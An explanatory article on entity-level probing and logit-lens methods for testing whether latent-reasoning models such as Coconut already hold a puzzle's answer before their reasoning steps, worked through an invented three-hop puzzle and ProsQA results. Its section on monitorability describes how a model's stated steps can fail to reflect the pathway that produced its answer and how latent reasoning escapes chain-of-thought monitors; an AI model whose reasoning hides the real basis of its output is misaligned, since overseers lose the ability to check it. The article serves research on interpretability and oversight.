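# Entity-level probing: testing whether a language model takes its answer from the question before it reasons

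## The question, the models and the puzzles

A large language model can answer a question immediately or produce intermediate reasoning first. Reasoning usually helps on problems that take several inferences, and developers now train models specifically to reason at length before they answer. But when a correct answer follows a series of steps, we cannot tell from that alone whether the steps produced it. The model may already have had the answer when it reached the end of the question, and not needed the steps.

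Entity-level probing is a way to tell these cases apart. A researcher gives the model a puzzle about entities, which are named things such as people and invented categories. The researcher reads the model's internal state before and during the reasoning to identify which entity is the leading candidate at each point. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, applied the technique to models that reason in vectors instead of words. In Coconut, the best known of these, they found that the final answer was already the leading candidate at the start. How to interpret this finding depends on how such models work and what the puzzles allow.

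### A puzzle in three hops

Here is a small puzzle of the kind these studies use, with invented words so that no model can know the answer from its training text:

> Every drusk is a neff. Mira is a sorn. Every tavin is a brole. Owen is a drusk. Every neff is a vost. Every sorn is a plim. Mira is a tavin. Every drusk is a vost. Every brole is a keth. Every tavin is a lurr. Is Mira a keth or a vost?

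Mira is a tavin, every tavin is a brole, and every brole is a keth, so Mira is a keth. Each step from one entity to the next is a hop, and the correct next entity is tavin, then brole, then keth. Keth is the correct answer, called the target. The remaining statements are distractors. Mira is also a sorn, which leads to plim but no further, and a tavin is also a lurr, which leads to no other entity. Vost belongs to a separate family that starts from Owen. A person would probably write down "tavin" and "brole" on the way, or work backwards from the two candidates.

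### What the model holds at the end of the question

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. GPT-2, the small 2019 model that Coconut builds on, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers.

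A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. At the end, the model converts the final layer's hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If $h_t$ is that hidden state and $W$ is the model's output matrix, the probabilities are $\text{softmax}(Wh_t)$, where softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

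Within its layers, the model uses attention to update the vector at each position with a weighted mixture of information from other positions. Models that generate text use causal attention, which means that each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. In the puzzle, "Every tavin is a brole" comes before "Mira is a tavin", so no hidden state over the earlier statement can contain the conclusion that Mira is a brole. The question comes last, so no hidden state at the positions before it can depend on which two candidates it offers.

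The whole method relies on a consequence of this rule, which is that the hidden states at the last token of the question depend only on the question. Here, as in the datasets, "the question" means the statements together with the final sentence. Finding keth in those hidden states would prove little by itself, since the text mentions keth. But if keth is clearly ahead of vost, the model has already favoured the right candidate, by whatever means, before any reasoning step.

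Each layer operates on the output of the layer below, so a forward pass through GPT-2 allows twelve rounds of processing in sequence. Three hops might well fit within one pass, but a long enough chain will not, and the model then needs to write out reasoning steps. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, that in a standard transformer information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the written reasoning.

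### Steps in words and steps in vectors

When a model writes "Mira is a tavin", it puts a result from its top layer into the text, and that result becomes input to its bottom layer on the next pass. A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps written out in this way.

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) proposed that models reason without putting each step into words. They argue that most tokens in a written chain of reasoning serve only fluency, while a few involve difficult decisions, yet the model uses nearly the same computation on each. Their system, Coconut (from "chain of continuous thought"), passes the hidden state itself to the next step instead of turning it into a word. Each such reasoning step is called a latent thought.

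The loop is simple. Immediately after the question, at position $i$, stands a marker that opens the latent phase. The model computes the last-layer hidden state there, $h_i$. Ordinarily it would convert $h_i$ into a token and then take in that token's embedding, the input vector that belongs to the token. Coconut skips both conversions and uses $h_i$ directly as the input at position $i+1$. This yields $h_{i+1}$, which becomes the input at position $i+2$, and so on. At a position $t$ within the latent phase, the full sequence of inputs is therefore

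$$e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i),\; h_i,\; h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{t-1}$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$. After a set number of rounds another marker closes the latent phase, and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens. For puzzles like Mira's the number is six, however many hops the puzzle has. The longest route from question to answer then runs through seven passes of 12 layers, or 84 layers in a row.

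The first latent thought is $h_i$, the hidden state at the end of the question. The marker adds no information about the puzzle, so this thought depends only on the question. The loop can contribute only from the second thought onwards.

Information from the question can also reach the answer without passing through the latent thoughts, because the model still attends to every hidden state over the question while it writes its answer. A standard Coconut model that ignored its latent thoughts would therefore still have all the information it needed. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, built a variant that has to answer from the latent thoughts alone.

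The design is attractive largely because it generates fewer tokens and takes less time. On the puzzle dataset described below, Hao and colleagues report that Coconut generates 14.2 tokens per puzzle and takes 0.15 seconds, while the same base model with a written chain generates 49.4 tokens and takes 0.47 seconds. The drawback is that such models are hard to monitor because their reasoning is not in natural language, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) note in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*

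### How Coconut learns to drop the words

Gradient descent on questions and answers did not teach the model to use latent thoughts well. When Hao and colleagues tried it, with the latent thoughts in place from the beginning, the result was no better than a model without any reasoning steps. They therefore start from written chains and replace the steps one at a time. Applied to Mira's puzzle, the stages look like this:

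| Stage | Steps replaced by latent thoughts | Text the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | Mira is a tavin. Every tavin is a brole. Every brole is a keth. Mira is a keth. |
| 1 | the first | Every tavin is a brole. Every brole is a keth. Mira is a keth. |
| 2 | the first two | Every brole is a keth. Mira is a keth. |
| 3 | all three | Mira is a keth. |

Longer puzzles continue to stage 6. Each stage lasts five epochs (passes through the training set), and the model then stays in the last stage until epoch 50. In general, $c$ latent thoughts replace each written step, so stage $k$ has $k \times c$ of them. For these puzzles $c$ is 1, while for school arithmetic Hao and colleagues use 2.

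The training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, covers only the remaining text, not the latent thoughts. Hao and colleagues stress that the objective therefore trains a latent thought only to help predict what follows, not to compress the sentence it replaced. In their view, this leaves the model free to find representations that may be better than language, and they interpret what it finds as a search along several paths at once.

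The same freedom also lets the model get from the question to "Mira is a keth" without the steps. The answer appears in every row of the table, so any method of doing this lowers the loss at every stage. From stage 3 on, the loss on this puzzle measures only the answer. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) connects Coconut's tendency to map questions directly to answers with this repeated exposure, and proposes a revised scheme that scores only the next step during the early stages.

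Some Coconut models learned differently. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also study small models that start from random weights instead of from GPT-2. They train these on a schedule in which the model has to predict the $i$-th entity on the path after $i$ latent thoughts. In Mira's case, it would have to predict tavin after one latent thought, brole after two and keth after three. This schedule ties each latent thought to a particular hop, which the original stages never do, so a result for one kind of Coconut may not hold for the other.

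### ProsQA

Mira's puzzle is a small version of an item from ProsQA ("Proof with Search Question-Answering"), the dataset that Hao and colleagues made to test Coconut. Each item describes a directed acyclic graph in sentences, with entities as nodes and statements as edges. "Directed" means that each edge goes one way (every tavin is a brole, but not every brole need be a tavin), and "acyclic" means that no path leads back to where it began. The final sentence gives a start entity $r$ and two candidates, $c_0$ and $c_1$, exactly one of which can be reached from $r$, so guessing at random gets half of the items right.

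The real puzzles are much larger than Mira's. A graph has 23 nodes and 36 edges on average, and the shortest path from the start entity to the target is three to six hops long, with an average of 3.8. There are 17,886 puzzles for training, 300 for validation and 500 for testing. If two models' validation accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, the difference is fewer than three puzzles. Some of the same studies also use PrOntoQA, an older dataset of true-or-false questions that generally has fewer distracting paths.

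A program builds each graph from two roots, the start entity and a rival (Owen, in Mira's puzzle). It adds nodes one by one and connects each to a random number of existing nodes, favouring those further from a root so that the paths grow long. In 35 per cent of cases it forbids the new node to descend from the rival, and in another 35 per cent it forbids descent from the start entity. In the remaining 30 per cent it allows any connection. Both candidates are end points; the correct one descends only from the start entity, and the wrong one only from the rival. The program puts the two candidates in random order, so always choosing the first one named will not work.

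Hao and colleagues balance the sizes of the two families for the same reason, to keep the model from answering by a shortcut, but they did not entirely succeed. Fewer statements tend to lead to the correct candidate than to the wrong one. Cheng and Zhang found that their extended version of ProsQA had inherited this feature from the original procedure, even though they took care to remove superficial features. Mira's puzzle has the same defect, since one statement ends in "keth" and two end in "vost".

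### Surface cues, shortcuts and early answers

A model could therefore get Mira's puzzle right by counting. The count is a surface cue, a feature of the puzzle that correlates with the answer without determining it. If we add "Every gadd is a keth" and "Every hulm is a keth", a model that relies on the count will change its answer to vost, although nothing about Mira has changed.

"Shortcut" is a broader term for any route to the answer that skips the intermediate reasoning steps. Counting is one example. A model might also go from Mira to tavin to brole to keth inside a single forward pass, one hop after another in successive layers. That inference would be sound and would still work with the two extra statements added, but it is a shortcut because the written or latent steps that follow play no part in it.

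An early answer is one that can be read from the hidden states by the end of the question, before any reasoning step. The term refers only to timing, not to how the model arrived at the answer, whether by counting or by inference, or whether the model goes on to use it. A model could have an early answer without taking a shortcut. For example, it could hold keth at the end of the question and still take its final answer from the steps, so that a false step would lead it to a false conclusion.

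A probe at the end of the question can also miss an answer that doesn't depend on the written steps. Because the model can attend to the question at any time, it could write three sentences that play no part in its answer and only then work out keth from the original statements. Surface cues can influence the steps too. Cheng and Zhang's chain-of-thought model picked its first step partly by how many statements led into and out of each neighbour of the start entity, so the cue affected the written chain instead of bypassing it.

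Published work does not distinguish between these terms. Hao and colleagues write about preventing "model shortcuts", by which they mean surface cues. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute a "shortcut solution" to Coconut, meaning that the model obtains an answer in one forward pass and then copies it through its latent thoughts. Reading the second phrase in the first sense would imply that Coconut guesses, which would need separate evidence.

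### Why it matters to someone checking the reasoning

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers invest in monitoring chains of thought, in which an automated system reads what a model writes before it acts and flags signs of intended misbehaviour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends monitorability as a key metric in decisions about development and deployment in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, describe how such monitoring could fail if a model writes a step but then computes its answer through an internal pathway that doesn't use it. If Mira's answer came from the count, the three written statements would be true and relevant but nearly useless as a check, because a monitor could approve all of them without detecting what the answer depended on.

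A chain of thought can be useful without being a complete record. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores whether a human can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the output, but leaves it to other tests to check whether it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Korbak and colleagues are most hopeful about monitoring tasks too long for a standard transformer to complete in one pass through its layers, because it then has to write some of its work as text. Latent thoughts remove that need by looping results back to the first layer without producing text, so anyone checking a model like Coconut has only its vectors to examine.

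## How entity-level probing works

A latent thought in Coconut is a list of 768 unlabelled numbers, so researchers have to decode it to see which entity it makes most likely. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use the model's own output layer, which normally turns a hidden state into probabilities for the next token. They apply it at every reasoning step, both to Coconut and to a model that writes out its steps, and track how the probabilities of the puzzle's entities change.

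### From a hidden state to an entity belief

The procedure is as follows:

1. Take the final-layer hidden state at each reasoning position, beginning with step 0, the end of the question.
2. Apply the model's output layer to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Keep only the probabilities of the entities in the puzzle.
4. Rescale these to sum to one.
5. Sort the entities into four groups by their role at that step, and add up the probabilities in each group.
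6. Average the group totals over many puzzles, separately for each step.

The rescaled probability of an entity is its entity belief. ("Belief" is only a name for this number.) Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe the calculation in words. In symbols, if $h_t$ is the final-layer hidden state at step $t$, $W$ the output matrix and $E$ the set of entities in the puzzle, the belief in entity $e$ is

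$$b_t(e) = \frac{p_t(e)}{\sum_{e' \in E} p_t(e')}, \qquad p_t = \text{softmax}(W h_t)$$

Both the numerator and the denominator contain the same softmax total over the whole vocabulary, which cancels. If $w_e$ is the row of $W$ that belongs to $e$, this leaves

$$b_t(e) = \frac{\exp(w_e \cdot h_t)}{\sum_{e' \in E} \exp(w_{e'} \cdot h_t)}$$

The belief therefore depends only on how well the hidden state matches the rows for the puzzle's entities. The calculation leaves out every other word, so the belief doesn't show how much probability the entities originally had in total. A belief of 0.6 in keth could come from a vector that strongly predicts "keth", or from one that gives almost all the probability to "is" and only one per cent to all the entities combined. Reporting the entities' combined probability alongside the beliefs would help distinguish these cases.

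In Coconut, step 0 is the vector that the model computes at the opening marker and feeds back as its first latent thought. Dilgren and Wiegreffe call this vector "latent 0". In a written chain, the natural place to read is just before the model names a new entity, such as after "Mira is a" or "Every tavin is a", because the output layer has to produce a name there.

If the model wrongly writes "Mira is a sorn" first, its later positions no longer match the hops of the correct solution. A researcher can prevent this with teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the correct chain instead of letting it write its own. But then a model that favoured sorn at step 0 still receives "Mira is a tavin" before step 1, so its early mistakes do not carry over.

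The row $w_e$ corresponds to a single token, but many invented names take several. In an example from *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, "gerpus" splits into "ger", "p" and "us". Scoring only the first token is simple, but it fails when two entities in a puzzle begin with the same token. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues do not specify how they score multi-token names. Their small models trained from scratch should avoid the problem, because they use a simplified, symbolic version of ProsQA with a 40-token vocabulary.

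Hao and colleagues use a different read-out for long names. They end the latent phase early so that the model continues in words, then calculate the probability of the first concept it would write by multiplying the probabilities of the name's tokens. In an invented example, if "ger" has a probability of 0.5, "p" after "ger" has 0.8, and "us" after both has 1.0, then "gerpus" has 0.4. This measures what the model would write after a latent thought. It takes extra forward passes, so some of the preference it finds may come from computation after the thought. Applying the output layer directly to the thought avoids this problem.

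### Four groups of entities

An average over puzzles needs categories, because "tavin" means nothing outside Mira's puzzle. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use four. Besides the correct next entity and the target, there are wrong neighbours, which are the other entities one hop from the present position, and "other", which holds the rest. For the running puzzle, the groups are:

| Step | Correct next | Wrong neighbours | Target | Other |
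|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | tavin | sorn | keth | Mira, Owen, drusk, neff, vost, brole, plim, lurr |
| 1 | brole | lurr | keth | Mira, Owen, drusk, neff, vost, sorn, plim, tavin |
| 2 | keth, counted as target | none | keth | the remaining ten |

At the last hop, the correct next entity is the target, so the two groups merge. The third reading is the end of a three-hop puzzle but the middle of a five-hop one, so researchers have to treat puzzles of different lengths separately. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues make separate plots for puzzles of three, four and five hops.

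The groups do not fit every entity. By the published definition, "other" covers entities that the model cannot reach from its current position. At step 0, brole fits none of the four groups, because it can be reached from Mira but only in two hops. The table puts it under "other" because the shares have to add up to one, so a model that was thinking two hops ahead would appear to favour an irrelevant entity. "Other" also includes Vost, the wrong candidate, which causes a larger problem discussed below.

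The groups also differ in size. If a model had no preference among the eleven entities in Mira's puzzle, "other" would get 8/11 of the belief at step 0, or 73 per cent, and the target would get 9 per cent. So a plot in which "other" is the largest area does not mean that the model favours a wrong entity. In an average ProsQA puzzle, with 23 entities, the target would get only about 4 per cent by chance, so a share of 30 per cent would be about seven times chance.

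### What each account predicts

Suppose first that Coconut takes the answer from the question. The target should then lead at step 0 and keep its lead, without tavin or brole overtaking it along the way. The numbers that follow are invented. At step 0, the output layer gives keth a probability of 0.12, vost 0.03, tavin 0.02, sorn 0.01, and the other seven entities 0.02 in total. The eleven entities together have 0.20, and ordinary words have the remaining 0.80. Dividing each entity's probability by 0.20 gives beliefs of 0.60 for keth, 0.15 for vost, 0.10 for tavin, 0.05 for sorn and 0.10 for the rest combined. "Other" is vost plus the rest, or 0.25.

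If the model instead works through the puzzle one hop at a time, the correct next entity should lead at steps 0 and 1, and the target only at the end. The same calculation at each step might produce these two patterns:

| Invented pattern | Step | Correct next | Wrong neighbours | Target | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer taken from the question | 0 | 0.10 (tavin) | 0.05 (sorn) | **0.60** | 0.25 |
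| | 1 | 0.08 (brole) | 0.04 (lurr) | **0.66** | 0.22 |
| | 2 | – | – | **0.72** | 0.28 |
| One hop at a time | 0 | **0.62** (tavin) | 0.18 (sorn) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| | 1 | **0.68** (brole) | 0.12 (lurr) | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| | 2 | – | – | **0.85** | 0.15 |

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues report the upper pattern for the Coconut model built on GPT-2 and the lower one for the written-chain model.

Superposition, in which one hidden state holds several possible next steps at once, would be a variant of the lower pattern. Step 0 might then give tavin 0.45 and sorn 0.40. Averages alone cannot establish superposition, because if tavin scored 1.0 in six puzzles out of ten and the wrong neighbour scored 1.0 in the other four, they would average 0.6 and 0.4 even though no single state held both. An average of 0.60 for the target could likewise come from near-certainty in some puzzles and no preference in others.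 The share of puzzles in which the target leads would settle whether it does.

The comparison also assumes that each latent thought corresponds to a hop, which Coconut's original training schedule does not require. A model could reach the entities in the right order but at different steps from the labels, such as tavin at step 1 and brole at step 3, and the plot would not show this progress. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) avoids the assumption by recording the probability of each candidate at every latent step and relating it to the candidate's depth in the graph. This tests only whether deeper entities gain probability later than shallower ones, regardless of the exact step.

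For the written-chain model, the lower pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers train such a model to write the correct next entity, and the output layer converts its hidden state into that prediction. When the model is about to write "tavin", tavin must therefore score highest, but the model might still hold keth in a form that the output layer does not express then. The model does not have to write a word at a latent position, so no entity has to score highest there for this reason.

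### A logit lens, not a trained classifier

The read-out is a logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist described in 2020. It applies the model's own output layer to a hidden state and needs no training. Researchers usually apply it to lower layers to see how a prediction forms within one forward pass. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues read entity beliefs at the final layer, where the lens gives the model's ordinary output probabilities, but at positions where Coconut would not normally use them.

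No trained probe appears in the paper or its appendices. Readers could easily assume otherwise, because "probing" often means training a classifier and the abstract mentions "Logit Lens and entity-level probing" side by side. The abstract of the workshop version, *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking*, names the same two techniques.

The output layer can be applied to a latent thought, although Hao and colleagues note that latent thoughts are not meant to be turned back into language. Training never scores the output at latent positions, so a thought could encode keth in a way that $W$ does not pick up. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues justify the read-out by pointing out that the weights are shared, so it in effect measures the similarity between a thought and the vocabulary's tokens. GPT-2 uses one matrix both to turn tokens into input vectors and to score its output,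 so a latent thought with a high score for "keth" resembles the input the model would have received if "keth" had been written there. Coconut feeds the thought back as an input, which makes that resemblance at least relevant to what happens next.

The logit lens cannot learn to solve the puzzle itself, because all its weights come from the model. So if keth clearly beats vost in many puzzles, the preference was already in the hidden state. Failing to find keth is much weaker evidence that the answer is absent, because the hidden state may contain it in a form the lens does not detect.

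### Probes that need training

To search for other forms, a researcher can train a small classifier on hidden states from many puzzles whose answers are known. Let $h_e$ be the hidden state at the last token of a mention of entity $e$, and let the label $y_e$ be 1 if $e$ is the target and 0 if it isn't. A linear probe computes

$$\hat{y}_e = \sigma(w \cdot h_e + b)$$

where $w$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ a learned constant, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the probe's estimate of the probability that $e$ is the target. For GPT-2, such a probe has 768 weights and one constant. Training adjusts them to minimise the cross-entropy loss,

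$$-\,y_e \log \hat{y}_e - (1-y_e)\log(1-\hat{y}_e)$$

which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The researcher then scores the probe on puzzles that it did not see in training.

A two-layer nonlinear probe puts another step in between:

$$\hat{y}_e = \sigma\big(v \cdot \max(0,\, A h_e + a) + c\big)$$

Here $A$ is a matrix that forms, say, 100 weighted sums of the hidden state, $a$ shifts them, the maximum sets any negative value to zero, and $v$ and $c$ combine the results. With 100 intermediate values, this probe has 77,001 parameters. It can detect conditions such as two components having the same sign, which no weighted sum can express, but the extra capacity makes it harder to distinguish what the model computed from what the probe computed.

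The logit lens and the linear probe have the same form. To compare the two candidates, the logit lens uses

$$\log \frac{b_t(\text{keth})}{b_t(\text{vost})} = (w_{\text{keth}} - w_{\text{vost}}) \cdot h_t$$

which is also a weighted sum of the hidden state. The difference is that the model supplies the weights, while a linear probe gets its own from labelled examples. It can therefore find an answer that the output layer does not express.

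In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) trained a linear probe on a language model's hidden states and showed that it could recover the current properties and relations of entities as a text described changes to them.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, apply linear probes to the question of when an answer becomes available. Their puzzles are short chains of arithmetic, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", in which every value is a single digit. The probe picks the digit with the highest score:

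$$\hat{d} = \arg\max_{d \in \{0,\dots,9\}} (W' h_{t,l} + b')_d$$

They train a separate probe for each combination of token position $t$, layer $l$ and variable, using 10,000 hidden states for training and 2,000 more for testing. No equation appears in both sets, so a probe cannot succeed by memorising equations. They then find the earliest position at which a probe in any layer is more than 90 per cent accurate. They also compare the best accuracy before the written chain begins with the best accuracy afterwards.

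Kudo and colleagues' puzzles all have the same format within a difficulty level, so the tenth token plays the same role in each. ProsQA puzzles vary in length and order, so a researcher applying this method to them has to match positions by role, such as the last token of the question. Accuracy can also be misleading if the probe judges every entity separately. An average puzzle has 23 entities, so a probe that labels them all "not the target" is right 22 times out of 23, or 96 per cent of the time, without having learned anything. Choosing between the two candidates is a fairer test, because random guessing is right only 50 per cent of the time.

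A probe's score needs to be compared with a baseline that accounts for chance and regularities in the data. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026), which studies a model that runs its layers repeatedly, reports that a trained probe scored 0.102 on a forty-class task at the last position before the answer. Though low, this was higher than both the 0.046 scored by a control with zero steps and the 0.064 that was the highest score in 1,000 random permutations. The study also fixed its two reading positions in advance, each with its own threshold, so that a good result at one could not make up for a bad result at the other. Without such a rule, a search over every layer and token will usually find a result that looks positive.

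### Where to read

An entity's hidden state is of use only if the model has already met the information that makes the entity right or wrong. Kudo and colleagues work out the earliest point at which each value could be known. In "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3", the model cannot have the value of A until it reaches the second equation. But A equals 6 whether or not anyone asks for it. In ProsQA, keth becomes the target only when the final sentence asks about Mira, so an early mention of keth cannot reflect that choice. I.e., the same word offers different information at different places:

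| Position | What its hidden state can depend on |
|---|---|
| "keth" in "Every brole is a keth" | the first nine statements |
| "keth" in "Is Mira a keth or a vost?" | all ten statements, the start entity and one candidate |
| "vost" in the same sentence | all of that and the other candidate |
| the marker after the question | the whole question |

When keth is mentioned in the ninth statement, the model has already read all the statements that link keth to Mira, so keth's hidden state there could show that keth descends from Mira. It could not show that Mira matters to the question, because the model has not yet read the final sentence, which might have asked about Owen instead.

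A probe at that early position may still predict the target better than chance, because ProsQA tends to have fewer statements leading to the correct candidate and a probe could learn to use that pattern. The early position is a useful control because the probe's accuracy there cannot come from an answer to the question, so only the improvement at later positions can be evidence of one.

The candidates' mentions in the final sentence are not equivalent because the model reads one before the other. When it processes "keth", it has not reached "vost" and cannot compare the two, though it can already check whether Mira leads to keth. ProsQA puts the candidates in random order, so the target comes first half the time. A researcher comparing the two mentions should check each order separately, or read both candidates from the marker after the question, where entity beliefs are measured.

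Beliefs read at the marker can also mislead. Keth and vost are both likely to get a high belief just because the question has named them and the model's training answers always end in one of the two names offered. Suppose that the beliefs at step 0 are 0.46 for keth, 0.44 for vost and 0.10 for everything else (again, invented numbers). Keth ranks first, but the model barely favors it over vost. A four-group plot that counts vost as "other" would show the target slightly behind that group, without showing that vost accounts for most of the group's belief.

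The opposite can also happen. If the values were 0.70 for tavin, 0.12 for keth and 0.01 for vost, the plot would show a model taking its first hop. Yet the model prefers keth, the right candidate, to vost, the wrong one, by twelve to one, and may well have an early answer. The method therefore needs two comparisons. Comparing the target with all other entities shows whether the model favors the final answer or the next hop at that step, while comparing it with the wrong candidate shows whether the model has begun to distinguish the two candidates.

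### Taking the latent thoughts away

Reading the hidden states doesn't show whether the model needs the latent steps, so Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also use a test called no-latent evaluation. They give the trained Coconut model the question with no latent thoughts and score its answer. If accuracy hardly changes, the model can get most answers without the latent steps. The GPT-2 model's accuracy fell only slightly in this test.

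No-latent evaluation keeps a trained model's weights fixed and tests whether that model depends on its latent thoughts. Some of Hao and colleagues' baselines are new models trained without latent thoughts, which are used to measure what that kind of training can achieve.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe use a finer version that closes the latent phase after zero to five thoughts instead of the full six. They compare each answer with the one the model gives after all six, whether or not that answer is correct. The "first match" is the smallest number of thoughts that produces the same answer as the full run. The "stable match" is the number from which the answer no longer changes. If the model answered Mira's puzzle with vost, vost, keth, vost, keth, keth and keth after zero to six thoughts, the first match would be at two and the stable match at four. A first match alone can be luck, since a model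 that wavers between two candidates will soon give the final answer.

Comparing the probabilities a model gives to "Mira is a keth" and "Mira is a vost" directly after the question prevents it from writing out reasoning steps before it answers. This matters because, in Hao and colleagues' experiments, a Coconut model that gets fewer latent thoughts is expected to write the remaining steps in words. If it did so in an evaluation with no latent thoughts, a high score would not show that it could answer without reasoning steps. The comparison also gives a guessing model a score of about 50 per cent, whereas a guessing model that writes freely may name something that is neither candidate and score lower.

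The two tests can disagree. If the target leads at step 0 but accuracy falls sharply without latent thoughts, the model may have an early answer but still need the thoughts to output it, or removing the thoughts may have created an input unlike those in its last stage of training. If the target does not lead but accuracy stays high, the model may hold the answer in a form that the output layer does not read, or work it out from the statements while it writes "Mira is a". If the target leads at step 0 and accuracy stays high without the thoughts, the latent steps are probably unnecessary for most puzzles, although the model could have reached its early answer either by counting statements or by following the hops.

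## The case that the answer is taken from the question

For Coconut models built on pretrained language models, the two tests agree on ProsQA. The target leads at the end of the question, and removing the latent thoughts hardly lowers accuracy. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that such a model finds the answer in one forward pass and then carries it through its latent thoughts. Three other groups reached related conclusions by different methods. Together they make a strong case that these models don't need their latent thoughts for these puzzles. The evidence for copying and about larger models is weaker.

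### Accuracy without the latent thoughts

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on ProsQA. One learned to write out its steps, and the other followed Coconut's staged schedule. Both trained for 50 epochs with the same learning rate and batch size. They then repeated the comparison with three sizes of SmolLM2, a family of small open models. For the no-latent evaluation, they compared the probabilities of the two candidate answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

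| Accuracy | GPT-2 | SmolLM2-135M | SmolLM2-360M | SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 85.3% | 72.7% | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Coconut, all latent thoughts | 99.0% | 93.3% | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| Coconut, no latent thoughts | 99.0% | 92.3% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Points lost without them | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The percentages all correspond to whole numbers of puzzles out of the 300 in the validation set, so the largest drop is three puzzles. GPT-2 had only one training run, but the SmolLM2 models are independent replications. (The appendix says that each of them had "a fresh random initialization". Since it presents them as replications of the fine-tuned result, this presumably refers to the random seed and not to starting without pretrained weights.)

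Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe the result as a change of at most 1.0 per cent in the models' predictions, but a model's answers can change even if its accuracy doesn't. GPT-2 made three errors with latent thoughts and three without, so at most six of its 300 answers changed. SmolLM2-135M made 20 errors with latent thoughts and 23 without. If those errors were all on different puzzles, 43 answers changed, or 14 per cent.

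The workshop abstract, *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking*, reports that GPT-2 scores 96.6 per cent without latent thoughts. The full paper repeats this figure in its main text but gives 99.0 per cent in an appendix. Scoring explains at least part of the difference, because the model had to write its own answer for the lower figure but only had to choose between two candidates for the higher one. The puzzles also seem to differ, since 96.6 per cent is 483 of the 500 test puzzles and 99.0 per cent is 297 of the 300 validation puzzles. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues take the lower figure to mean that latent thoughts contribute about 3 per cent, but some of that contribution may only be help with writing a valid name.

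### The belief curves

To see what the latent thoughts contain, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues calculated entity beliefs for the Coconut version of GPT-2 on all 300 validation puzzles. They used only the first 50 for the written-chain version because teacher forcing over full chains takes more computation.

On five-hop puzzles, the target dominates Coconut's beliefs from step 0 to the end. In the written-chain model, the correct next entity leads during the early steps, and the target leads only at the last step. The three-hop and four-hop puzzles show the same contrast.

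The five-hop curve for the written chain uses only some of those 50 puzzles. But training almost guarantees that curve, so Coconut's curve is the informative one, and it has the larger sample. Coconut's curve also rules out the possibility that both candidates score highly just because the question names them. The wrong candidate counts as "other", so a target that dominates the whole distribution must score well above it.

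In a second measurement, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied the logit lens after each of the 12 layers and computed the entropy of the resulting distribution, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. At the written-chain positions, entropy starts high and settles by layers 8 to 9. At the latent positions it is low in every layer, so the vector that enters the network already points to a particular token. This is consistent with the latent thought already containing the answer, although entropy alone cannot identify the token.

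Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked separately at 17 exceptions among the 500 test puzzles. The model answered these correctly with latent thoughts and incorrectly without them. The target had only about 25 to 35 per cent of the belief on these puzzles, and "other" had about 70 per cent. The written-chain model still went through them hop by hop. The researchers suggest that latent thoughts may matter here, and propose an "echo chamber" effect in which repeated passes strengthen a weak early preference for the target. The wrong candidate could account for much of "other", so we can't tell from the curve whether the model favoured the wrong answer at first or favoured neither.

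### From an early lead to copying

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues infer "answer first, then copy" from three findings: the target leads at step 0, no intermediate entity leads afterwards, and the model answers nearly as well without its latent thoughts.

The claim that the model has the answer early is well supported for ProsQA. It is less certain that each latent thought copies the answer from the previous one, because every latent position can attend to the whole question. The model could instead find keth again at each step from the original statements, and the belief curve would look the same. The result also doesn't show how the first pass arrives at the answer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues acknowledge that models may have internalised the reasoning steps, a possibility their experiments do not investigate.

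The results on PrOntoQA fit an early answer but not simple copying. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe the behaviour there as similar, but "other" accounts for about 80 per cent of Coconut's entity belief at every step and the target for very little, partly because the answer to a PrOntoQA question is "True" or "False" rather than an entity's name. They therefore also measured the probability of the correct label relative to the wrong one. It was about 93 per cent before the latent thoughts, fell to about 60 per cent during them, and recovered afterwards.

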